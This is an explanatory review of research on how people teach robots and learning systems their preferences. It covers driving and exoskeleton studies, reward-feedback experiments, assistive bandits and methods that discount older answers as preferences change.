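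Differences between tasks can cause a similar mistake. In the study, the robot tried to reuse the preference it had learned in one task for the next. If a user wants a slow, smooth motion for the dish but a quick push for the door, she will correct the robot when it moves on to the door. Her answers contradict each other only if the robot applies one preference to both tasks. The tasks were short and involved only a robot arm, and people might care more about humanlike motion in a robot that looks like a person.

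### Driving a car and being driven

Clumsiness is a less likely explanation when people demonstrate something they do every week. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students with driving licences drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the course in four styles. These were the student's own recorded driving, another student's driving, and an aggressive and a defensive style recorded by the researchers. After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

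The students did not know that one of the recordings was theirs. In a pilot study, people had recognised their own driving from its jerky braking, which came from the simulator's stiff pedal. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the controls, smoothed the recordings, and changed the scenery and the order of the tasks. They measured how defensive each driving style was by combining features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

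On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The other six gave their own driving the highest rating, or tied for highest, on every task. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test treated about 60 answers from 15 people as if each came from a different person, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. When Basu and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, they found significant differences in only two. In another task, changing lanes behind a slowing car, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own.

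Depending on the task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the driving style they considered closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. Across all the tasks, how defensively students believed they drove correlated at 0.86 with how defensively they wanted the car to drive, but at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. One student watched a replay of their own lane change and objected that the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

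The questionnaire may partly explain the correlation of 0.86. The students rated how much they liked each style and how similar it was to their own in the same interview, and people who like a style may assume that they drive that way. Still, the result suggests that a user could sincerely ask for a car that drives like her, be unhappy with an exact copy, and then accept a more cautious car as a faithful one. Her request would not have changed, but her own driving would have been a misleading demonstration of what she wanted.

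Later work also found a gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, only some drivers preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Drivers had trouble telling the styles apart, and those who misidentified their own driving gave it mediocre ratings. *MAVERIC* (2023) starts from this gap and proposes a system that can drive more or less aggressively than the user does.

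The most likely reason for the gap is that driving and riding are different experiences. A driver knows when she is about to brake, while a passenger has to trust the car. Basu and colleagues expected the difference for this reason, and they cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. A student may therefore have had two stable preferences, one for driving and one for riding, with each session measuring one of them. The researchers didn't ask the students how they wanted to be driven before their first ride, so the results can't show whether riding changed their minds. A researcher could ask this question before the first ride, then repeat it after one ride and after ten.

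### Exoskeleton settings measured again and again

Exoskeleton studies come closer to a proper retest, because a researcher can ask for the same judgement many times in one day. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) studied 24 people without disabilities who walked with a powered brace on each ankle. Twelve had some knowledge of the technology and the rest had none. The brace pushes the foot down towards the end of each step. Participants adjusted the strongest push, or peak torque, and its timing until walking felt best.

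Participants used a touchscreen with a blank grid, on which one direction changed the exoskeleton's torque and the other changed its timing. The researchers didn't tell them what they were adjusting. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the researchers cleared the screen and randomised the layout for each trial, so a participant who wanted to return to her earlier setting had to find it by feel. This solves a problem with repeat labelling, where a person may repeat her earlier answers only because she remembers them.

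People found their preferred brace setting in 105 seconds on average and chose nearly the same one each time. Their preferred torque, or how hard the brace pushes, ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, while one person's choices typically varied by only 1.7 (the average standard deviation across trials). Their preferred timing for the push ranged from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle, the time from one step to the next with the same foot, and one person's choices typically varied by 1.5 percentage points. The range between people was nearly seven times the typical variation within a person for torque but just over three times for timing, so people's torque preferences are easier to tell apart.

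*Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* reports that users could consistently identify a preferred setting when they adjusted the stiffness of an artificial ankle. It adds that nobody knows whether their preferred settings are good for them in the long term.

Repeatability seems to depend on how researchers ask. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, people wearing an ankle exoskeleton marked their comfort on a line, then later rated the same settings again. The scores were not repeatable. Two ratings of the same setting could be expected to differ by about 40 millimetres, roughly the full range of scores people gave. The researchers also checked whether people rated each setting higher than, lower than or the same as the one before it. These comparisons matched across the two rounds only 48% of the time for one question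 and 46% for the other, compared with about a third expected by chance.

These people could see their previous mark on the line, so a lack of reference points can't fully explain the result. A more likely reason is that someone tuning the brace herself can go back and forth between two settings until she notices a difference, while someone rating a setting has to turn one impression into a number. The students who priced bets had a similar problem, and their prices also disagreed with their choices. Exoskeleton users would appear to keep changing their minds if a learning system relied on their comfort scores, but most would appear fairly stable if it let them turn the dial themselves.

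Participants who were new to exoskeletons chose higher torque as the experiment went on, and Ingraham and colleagues call preference "a dynamic quantity". They also found that the 12 knowledgeable participants preferred higher torque than the newcomers. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) describes this group as experienced with exoskeletons, but Exoskeleton Report says it included some people who had only heard of them. The difference between the groups may therefore come from knowledge, confidence or practice. The rise among the newcomers is better evidence for an effect of exposure, because it is a change within the same people.

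The average variation of 1.7 newton-metres doesn't show such a rise. Suppose one person chooses 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 newton-metres in five trials, and another chooses 12, 10, 14, 11 and 13. Both have a standard deviation of 1.6, so they look equally consistent. But the first person is asking for more each time, and a learner that averages her answers will give her 12 when she now wants at least 14. The second is only imprecise, and 12 is a good setting for her. A researcher has to look at the order of the answers to tell the two people apart.

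A newcomer to an exoskeleton may come to want more torque because her body has adapted, even if her goal is still to walk comfortably. Walking with the device takes practice, and a push that throws her off balance in the first ten minutes may help her after an hour. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before more training stopped reducing the energy they used. The newcomer may also want more torque because she has become less afraid of the device or has come to like a stronger push.

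Measurements over several days could help explain why the newcomers' preferred torque rose. If preferred torque levels off at about the same time as energy use, physical adaptation would be a good explanation. If it keeps rising long after the body has adapted, something else must be involved. Nobody in the study chose the maximum torque, so the newcomers weren't simply turning everything up.

Schäfer and colleagues measured energy use in an experiment with a hip exoskeleton. Eleven people used a small remote control to adjust the timing of the torque at four points in each stride. They needed 10.9 minutes on average and typically tried about 30 settings. Their final settings differed by up to 22.5% of the stride time. Walking with the preferred setting took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors producing no torque.

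But when the researchers moved each preferred timing by up to 8% of the stride time in either direction, the energy saved did not change significantly. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that people were also considering comfort, or that they preferred settings whose benefit doesn't depend on exact timing. Another possibility is that people had no strong preference within a wide range and stopped at the first setting that felt good. Measuring energy use can't distinguish between these explanations, but having people repeat the tuning could. Those who preferred a particular timing should return to it, while those who stopped when they were satisfied should end up elsewhere in the range.

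People changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and each person explored only about half the range that the group covered, so they may have missed settings they would have liked better. They started from the same setting and ended far apart, so the starting point did not determine the result, but it could still have influenced where each person stopped. Starting the same person from two different settings would show by how much. Schäfer and colleagues recommend more guidance during tuning so that people explore more systematically.

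Some recent methods collect data that could reveal changes in preference, but process it in ways that hide them. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine people rated settings of an ankle or elbow exoskeleton as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous, and compared each setting with the one before. The researchers put the answers through a consistency check and modelled only the final responses. This gives the learner cleaner data, but it excludes earlier answers that people revised, which could have been slips or the first signs of new preferences.

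*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people practised, then completed the whole search for a preferred setting twice, choosing between two settings 20 times in each run. The algorithm started afresh for the second run, so a researcher could compare a person's two results without the first set of answers influencing the second. Within a run, though, having no preference between two settings counted as one vote for each, which is the same record a person would leave by first preferring setting A and later preferring setting B.

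## Robot-training experiments in which the goal is assigned

The passengers in the driving study judged the car by their own tastes, so a changed answer could always mean a changed goal. Many robot-training experiments largely remove that possibility by giving every participant the same task. Feedback in these experiments still changes, often a great deal, and the more likely causes are the way people teach, what they believe about the robot, and mistakes. A learner built on the fixed-goal model would misinterpret many of these changes.

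### One reward signal for several messages

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a virtual robot in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, so the robot was unlikely to bake the cake by chance.

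Participants could train Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could attach to an object by clicking on it. They trained for as long as they liked. An experimenter then tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake without help and paid them between $5 and $10 depending on the result. The payment gave them a reason to stick to the assigned goal, and 17 of the 18 succeeded in teaching it to Sophie.

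Sophie's learning algorithm, Q-learning, treats a reward as feedback on what has just happened, and the instructions also described rewards as feedback. But many participants used them to point out what Sophie should do next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence was that 15 of the 18 participants gave a reward for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No useful step in the recipe leaves an empty bowl on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these people were telling Sophie to pick it up.

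The algorithm had no way to use such a request. After each action, Q-learning updates the action's stored value, Q:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value available next − old Q)

Suppose all the stored values are still zero and Sophie has just turned to face the shelf. The teacher clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "use this". The value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. Sophie is now more likely to turn to the shelf, though the teacher never asked for that. If the teacher later stops rewarding the turn, a learner that takes the rewards literally will record that the teacher no longer wants it.

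Participants had the same goal throughout, to have Sophie bake a cake, but they changed how they taught as they worked out how she learned. Many tried object rewards at first and gave them up because they didn't seem to work; the algorithm in fact ignored which object they had clicked on. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline, and for many participants it approached or exceeded one. In interviews, people said they had realised that their rewards were helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response.

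About 70% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or they may have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. In both cases, the share of praise in a teacher's feedback is a poor measure of how close the robot is to what she wants.

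### Feedback that depends on the current policy

Even a teacher who uses rewards only to judge the last action may judge the same action differently on different days. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people compare each action with what the learner usually does. Their measure of this difference is the advantage of an action a in a situation s:

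A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward.

Suppose a robot finishes its delivery by putting the coffee down at the far end of the teacher's desk, which is worth 5 to her. Early in training, the robot often spills some, and its deliveries are worth 3 on average. The far end of the desk is an improvement, so she gives +2. After more practice, the robot usually leaves the mug within reach, and its deliveries are worth 6 on average. The same action now earns −1. She valued it at 5 both times. (Putting the mug down ends the task, so its value doesn't depend on what the robot would do next. For earlier actions, Q changes along with the policy.)

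A learner that treated each rating as a measurement of the action's value would average +2 and −1 to get 0.5 and attribute the difference to noise. A learner designed to detect changes of goal could make a worse mistake and infer that the teacher no longer wants her coffee on the desk.

MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea in an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An ordinary actor-critic program has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the teacher's feedback. In the desk example, a delivery to the far end is worth 5. When the average delivery is worth 3, the teacher's +2 makes the far end more likely, which raises the average. Later, when the average is 6, the −1 makes the far end less likely, which is also correct because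 more deliveries worth 5 would lower the average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback always equals the advantage.

Feedback can therefore go out of date even when the goal stays the same. If the robot stored the early +2 and learned from it again a week later, it would drift back towards behaviour it had already improved on. So even if a teacher's recent answers predict her next answer better than her old ones do, that is not enough to show that she has revised her goal.

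Few teachers would give numbers as exact as +2. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH, each piece of feedback is −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of an adjustment but not its size. The reversal in the coffee example still occurs with this simpler feedback. The learner must also allow for the teacher's reaction time, which was 0.2 seconds in the original COACH work and just over a second in the 2019 paper. If this allowance is wrong, the learner applies praise to the wrong action, and the teacher looks inconsistent for a reason unrelated to her judgement.

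MacGlashan and colleagues tested their assumption on people as well. According to a survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), they tracked the feedback people gave while watching a series of predefined good, average or bad policies. People's feedback on a policy depended on the quality of the policies they had already seen.

This result closely resembles a gap in an order test, although the researchers were studying feedback, not how preferences form. Someone who sees average deliveries after bad ones may rate them higher than someone who sees them after good ones would, even if both people want the same thing. An order test that ended with ratings could therefore show a gap that researchers would wrongly attribute to constructed preferences. It would be safer to end by asking which behaviour each person would keep.

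The result also doesn't show that people adjust their feedback on purpose. A teacher may hold back praise to push the robot further, which is a strategy shift, or an average delivery may just look poor to her after several good ones. Asking people to judge the same series without teaching anyone would help separate these explanations.

The advantage only partly describes what Sophie's teachers did. Because V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, the advantage averages zero, so praise and criticism should balance in total. The 70% share of positive rewards doesn't by itself contradict this, since four rewards of +0.5 and one of −2 sum to zero even though 80% of them are positive. But the formula also implies that feedback should fade as the robot settles on the best actions, because V then approaches Q. Sophie's teachers gave more rewards as training went on. Some of those rewards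 were guidance or encouragement, which a comparison with the current policy doesn't describe.

People who share a goal can also disagree about what counts as progress towards it. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 while it played the card game Set. The player has to find three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. Everyone was helping the robot learn the same game and saw the same 34 moves. A wrong move could still include some of the right cards or follow the rule on some of the features. Nine participants gave partial credit only for the right cards, seven only for following the rule, and 20 for both.

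Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores and used each formula to train a separate program on a smaller version of the game. The programs solved 62.9% of new boards on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Participants who knew more about machine learning did not produce measurably better programs. An engineer who saw the worst program might well suspect that its teacher had a different goal.

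The formulas did not include the robot's earlier moves, yet on average they explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores. This suggests that feedback depended little on the robot's current policy, but nearly a quarter of the moves were correct solutions, which almost everyone scored at 10, and any sensible formula would fit those. Participants also knew that the robot would not learn during the session, so they had less reason to adjust their scores to its progress.

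### Responding to the robot's mistakes

Teachers may respond to a mistake by changing the form of their feedback as well as the score. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two of them, the arm added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the others, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the cup of tomatoes, spilled onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. The prompt was always "Please help the robot perform better". For each video, 32 participants could rate the robot as good or bad, or give it an instruction such as "move to left" or "open gripper". Another 30 typed whatever they liked. Everyone marked the part of the video their feedback referred to.

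Participants who chose from fixed feedback options tended to rate successes and give instructions after errors. They also spent longer on errors than on successes and marked shorter stretches of video for them. They tended to mark shorter stretches for errors they judged more severe (rank correlation −0.29), while severity was more weakly correlated with time spent (0.14). Participants who typed their own feedback wrote more after errors but spent no more time on them than on successes, and there was only weak evidence that they marked shorter stretches for errors.

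The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants considered this error the worst, yet they responded to it with a plain "bad" more often than they did to the other errors. One explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept", which is hard to fix by telling a robot arm where to move. People therefore chose their feedback based on what they thought had caused the error, as well as how bad it was.

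Participants watched recorded videos, so they never saw the robot respond to a correction. Every participant saw both successes and errors, but the comparison between them used a statistical test meant for separate groups, so the exact significance levels are doubtful. It is still fairly clear that a robot learner should interpret a teacher's switch from "good" to "move to left" as most likely a response to a mistake.

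Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, checked that participants knew the goal before teaching it. They gave 87 online participants two rules for sorting objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules, then teach them to a virtual learner with as few examples as possible. In the first round, the learner gave no sign of what it had learned. In the second, it showed which bin it predicted for each object before the object went into its bin.

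Some learners began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin for every object, and others could not take shape into account. With both kinds of learner, people who saw the predictions chose more examples from the outer ring, where the learner went wrong. The extra examples improved the results of the biased learners but could not help those that were unable to use shape. People still gave the latter more examples than before, and kept going until they realised that the learner would never learn the rule.

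This is a clear shift in strategy, because the teachers had just shown that they knew the rules, and they changed their examples when they found out what the learner was missing. However, everyone did the round without predictions first, so practice may account for part of the change.

A smaller experiment with a physical robot suggests that practice alone does not explain the change. Seventeen students taught the same task to a PR2 robot that had the nearest-bin bias and turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Only nine understood what the head movements meant. In the second round, these nine showed more objects from the outer ring, and their robot learned more. The other eight had taken the movement for a nod or thought that the robot was watching where the object came from, and they showed no such change despite having had as much practice. However, the groups were small, and the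 nine may have been more attentive teachers to begin with.

Two studies followed people's teaching over weeks, which allows them to show changes that sessions of 15 or 20 minutes can't. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, followed 40 people through five sessions each, and Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*, added 20 more. The five sessions took 25 days on average. Participants taught a robot to recognise 25 household objects, five per session, by putting each one on a table and saving pictures of it with a name. They then asked the robot to point to objects from that session or earlier ones.

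The researchers randomly assigned each person a robot with one of three learning methods. One trained only on the current session's pictures and so lost what it had learned before. Another stored a compact summary of each kind of object, and the last retrained on every picture so far. The robots found the following shares of the objects that people asked for:

| Learning method | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
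|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on new pictures only | 52% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| Stores a summary of each object | 53% | 54% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Retrains on all pictures | 59% | 61% | 48% | 46% | 51% |

Participants chose which objects to ask for, so the test was not the same for every robot. Even so, the first robot was clearly forgetting objects it had been taught. Ayub and colleagues expected people to teach this robot differently from the others, but the robot's learning method had no significant effect on how many pictures people saved, how many rounds of teaching they started or how often they retaught an object.

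People with experience programming robots were an exception. In the fifth session, those with the forgetful robot saved an average of 11.5 pictures of each object, while other people with the same robot saved 3.1. The experienced people were probably trying to make up for the robot's poor performance. This comparison splits a group of only 20 people in two, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

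The extra pictures were also a poor remedy, because more pictures of today's objects can't stop a robot from forgetting last week's. Teaching the old objects again might have helped, but only 11 of the 60 participants ever retaught an object from an earlier session, while 33 retaught one from the current session after the robot got it wrong. Teachers change strategy based on what they think has gone wrong, and they may be mistaken. Someone who saw only the saved pictures might conclude that the programmers had come to care more about the newest objects.

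### Rewriting a reward function for the same task

The teachers in these experiments gave ratings, instructions or examples, but engineers often write the reward function themselves. They may rewrite it many times while the task stays the same. Booth and colleagues (2023) studied this practice, which they call trial-and-error reward design.

Sophie's cake can show why people rewrite a robot's rewards. Suppose an engineer gives the robot 10 points for a finished cake and nothing for anything else. The robot almost never finishes a cake by chance, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The engineer adds 1 point for picking up the spoon, since the recipe needs one. The robot can now collect 20 points in 40 steps by repeatedly picking up the spoon and putting it down, while picking it up once and finishing the cake earns only 11. The engineer then changes the rule to reward only the first pick-up.

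The engineer has written three reward functions, and she wanted a cake every time. Engineers write reward functions partly to teach the learner, and they often revise one because the new version teaches better or corrects an error. A learner that took each version as a full statement of her wishes would wrongly infer that she had briefly cared about spoons instead of baking. As with the rules in the warehouse study, a revised reward function is weak evidence that the person's goal has changed.

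A separate measure of success would help tell the difference. If the engineer judges every version by how many cakes the robot finishes in 100 attempts, her goal has probably stayed the same. If she starts to accept a version that makes excellent batter but never uses the oven, she has at least changed her request, though perhaps not her goal.

### The limits of an assigned goal

Goal revision is absent from such studies mostly because their design gave participants little opportunity to act on a change of mind. If one of Sophie's teachers had decided that batter was enough, she would have earned less money. In the sorting experiment, a teacher whose learner could not use shape might have been happy to sort everything by distance, as the music student accepted three drum beats when four proved too difficult. But the experiment had fixed the rules, and the researchers would have counted her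 decision as poor teaching.

Researchers still use this design. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of generating preference queries on 25 people in two tasks. In one, a robot arm moved across a cluttered table, and the instructions were to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The researchers turned these instructions into a "ground-truth" reward function, meaning the answer that a perfect learner would reach. For the table, it gave a weight of −2 to passing over electronics, −0.1 to passing over fruit or accessories, and −1 to the length of the path. Participants therefore did not have to work out how much they minded the arm passing over a laptop, because the researchers had already set the weight.

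Each participant answered six queries per task for each of three methods. Tung and colleagues calculated the correlation between the scores from each learned reward function and those from the ground truth. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 and 0.51 for the other two methods. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38.

The researchers could calculate these numbers because they assigned the goal, which gave human teachers a known reward function, as simulated teachers have. If people had followed their own preferences, the researchers could still have checked how well each method predicted their later choices, but a wrong prediction might have meant either that the method had failed or that the person had changed her mind. Giving everyone the same goal also makes the comparison between methods fairer, since no method can do badly just because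 its users had unusually complicated tastes. Assigning the preference is a sensible way to test which method learns a settled preference fastest.

Assigning the goal becomes a problem when someone uses the accuracy figures to predict results for people who are still deciding what they want. A few participants in the table task had much less accurate results than the rest, and Tung and colleagues suggest that they may not have followed the instructions. That may be right, but a participant who looked at the options and decided that a short path over a camera was fine would have produced the same kind of result, and the study could not have told the two cases apart.

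An assigned goal also rarely specifies every trade-off. In the delivery task, the instructions told people to avoid asphalt and added that routes over grass might be less energy efficient. They did not state how much grass was worth crossing to avoid a stretch of asphalt. The ground truth, including its penalty for path length, assigned a penalty of 6 to each unit of distance on asphalt and 3 to each unit on grass. Three units of grass therefore had a penalty of 9, compared with 6 for one unit of asphalt, so the "correct" answer was to cross the asphalt. A participant who followed the instruction to avoid it would have lowered the measured accuracy. This may be one reason the results were worse for deliveries, although CRED also learned that task more slowly from simulated users, whose weights were exact.

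People fill such gaps with their preferences, and there are signs of this in the other experiments. One person watching the salad robot thought it should have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted it to pour into the exact centre of the bowl. In the household-object study, participants could choose the objects' names. In the first session, 67% called the green cup "cup". In the second, the most common name for a red cup was "red cup", though only 30% chose it. Some people may have refined their idea of what the robot should recognise. Others may just have needed a second name, and 16 of the 60 gave two different objects the same one. The researchers did not record people's reasons for choosing the names. Forgetting is a further complication, since one participant named the glue "Tom", forgot, and had to ask the robot to find Tom.

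A study could assign people a goal to measure how they teach, then let them choose their own. In the first half, everyone would train the robot to avoid electronics, and the researchers would record how each person's ratings changed as the robot improved. In the second half, each person would train the robot for her own use, with no score or payment. If her ratings then shifted far more than her first-half habits would predict, goal revision would be a more plausible explanation.

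## Learning algorithms for teachers who are still deciding

Outside an experiment, a robot usually has only its teacher's answers as evidence. Suppose the woman with the coffee rejects the short path over the desk five times in a row, then accepts it five times in a row. The fixed-goal model uses one acceptance rate for all ten answers. The best-fitting rate is 50%, which gives this exact sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If her acceptance rate instead switched from 10% to 90% after the fifth answer, the probability would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is more than 350 times higher.

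That comparison overstates the evidence for a switch, because it uses rates and a switch point chosen after seeing the answers. A fairer one averages over everything the learner didn't know beforehand. If every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start, a single fixed rate gives the sequence an average probability of 1 in 2,772. For a switch, the learner averages over both rates and the nine places where the switch could fall, which gives about 1 in 212. The sequence is then only 13 times as probable with a switch as without one. The probability that this teacher changed their mind also depends on how common such switches are. It is 93% if half of all teachers switch during ten answers, but 41% if only one in twenty does.

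Ten answers can therefore be fair evidence that something changed, but they give no evidence of what it was. She may have discovered, after several slow trips, that cold coffee bothers her more than the risk to the laptop. She may have constructed the preference because the robot responded to her rejections by showing the short path next to longer and longer detours, which made the short path look sensible. Or she may have changed strategy, answering first to stop the robot cutting the corner and now to correct its wide loops. All three explanations predict a low acceptance rate followed by a high one, so they fit the switch equally well.

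When a teacher who used to reject the short path starts accepting it, the robot's response should depend on why she changed. After a discovery, the robot can take the short path from now on. After a strategy shift, it should settle between the two extremes, or she will soon start rejecting the short path again. If she constructed the preference, the robot should offer the short path alongside other alternatives before relying on her answer.

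### Helping someone find out what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot whose user is still discovering her preferences. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with an unknown average payoff, and has to try poor arms to find the good ones. Her regret is the difference between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm she pulled, added up over all her pulls.

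The assistive version has two players, the woman and the robot. Suppose the robot can put the mug in four places on the desk, each of which suits her on some fraction of mornings. Every morning, she asks for a place based on how earlier mornings went. The robot puts the mug there or somewhere else, and she finds out whether the place suits her. The robot sees her requests and its own actions, but never whether the place suited her.

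If a teacher already knows what she likes and asks for her favourite place more often than any other, the robot can use the place she has requested most, and its expected total regret stays bounded however long they continue. If she is still learning what she likes, total regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in an ordinary bandit problem.

Following her most frequent request can also fail outright. Suppose she knows that the left side of the desk suits her on half of all mornings. The right side would suit her on 80%, but she first tried it on a bad morning. She now asks for the left every day, the robot takes her requests as evidence that the left is best, and neither of them tries the right again. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair has a nonzero chance of getting stuck permanently. A learner's mistake can persist because it affects what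 she tries next, whereas random slips would eventually cancel out.

A better rule works if she asks most often for the place with the best record so far. The robot tries every place on its own schedule, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise uses her most frequent request. Its experiments give her experience she wouldn't have looked for, and the average regret per round falls towards zero.

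If the robot's chance of choosing the wrong place among N is to be at most f, her requests must also contain at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which place is best. For four places and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success.

This requirement explains why a person who does better alone may be harder to help. Someone who plays "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same place after a good morning and for a random other place after a bad one. She does badly alone because she leaves even the best place after a single bad morning. But the robot can infer from each request how the previous morning went, so it can keep the records she doesn't and choose as well as if it had seen every outcome. A more careful person who has had forty good mornings on the left will sensibly ask for the left again after one bad morning, so the robot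 can't tell from her request that the morning was bad.

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people in a bandit task with four arms, 50 rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1. For each kind of person, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows her preferences |
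|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: a model of human choice that favours uncertain arms | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to the best possible play alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot improved the results of all four imperfect strategies. The win-stay, lose-shift player's regret fell to 3.5, close to the best unaided player's 3.2. The Gittins player had almost nothing to gain, and Chan and colleagues attribute her small loss to their approximate training method. Across these strategies and some variants, players whose first five choices revealed more about the best arm had lower regret when helped (correlation −0.82).

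The last column shows that a robot using the fixed-goal model, which ignores learning, usually did more harm than good. In a separate test, the robot only had to estimate the payoffs from five of the person's choices. For three of the five strategies, assuming that the person already knew her preferences left the robot with a worse estimate than it had before she chose anything. A wrong model of how she learns could also do harm. The player in the first row gained only when the robot had exactly the right model of her.

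*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) likewise reports that assuming stationary behaviour is harmful when people are learning. It also reports that learners can reveal more about their reward functions than people whose behaviour stays the same. One reason may be that a beginner shows how she ranks several options by trying them and dropping them one by one, while an expert shows only her favourite.

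In the assistive bandit, the average payoffs are unknown but never change. Trying the right side of the desk first could mislead the woman for a while, but it couldn't change which side suits her. The model therefore covers only discovery. Chan and colleagues tested it only on simulated people, and they list the simplicity of those people's strategies as a major limitation.

A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), simulated a cautious person who gives losses extra weight and a robot that treats her caution as a mistake and corrects for it. When the riskier arm gave higher returns, the robot's help raised her average return from 82 to 84, which was not a significant gain, while a player without the bias earned 100. When the safer arm gave higher returns, the robot's help lowered her return from 161 to 159,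 a small but significant loss. If she had wanted to avoid risk for its own sake, the robot would have been correcting a preference, not a mistake, in both cases.

### Giving old answers less weight

If preferences themselves change, a learner can let its record of them fade. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward function in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on time and multiply each answer's contribution to training by

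γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the person answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest answer counts in full, the one before it counts γ, the one before that γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes the fixed-goal model. With γ at 0.8, the five acceptances in the coffee example have a total weight of 3.4 and the five rejections 1.1, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75% instead of 50%.

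Son and colleagues tested their method on language models. They simulated drifting preferences partly by switching from one automatic scorer of answers to another, suddenly or gradually. The method clearly beat others that ignored time, and it matched the standard method when preferences stayed the same. These tests show that it can follow a change the researchers built in, but not how often people's own preferences drift like this or how a robot should choose γ for someone who has just started teaching it.

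The method gives older answers less weight, even if they are still accurate. If the woman has changed her mind about the laptop but still wants her coffee quickly, her early answers about speed also lose weight, and the robot has to ask again. *PEARL* (2026) addresses a similar problem across many users by forgetting selectively when only some of them have changed. Discounting older answers can improve predictions even when nobody's goal has changed, because feedback that depends on the robot's policy also goes out of date.

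### Letting the reward function change

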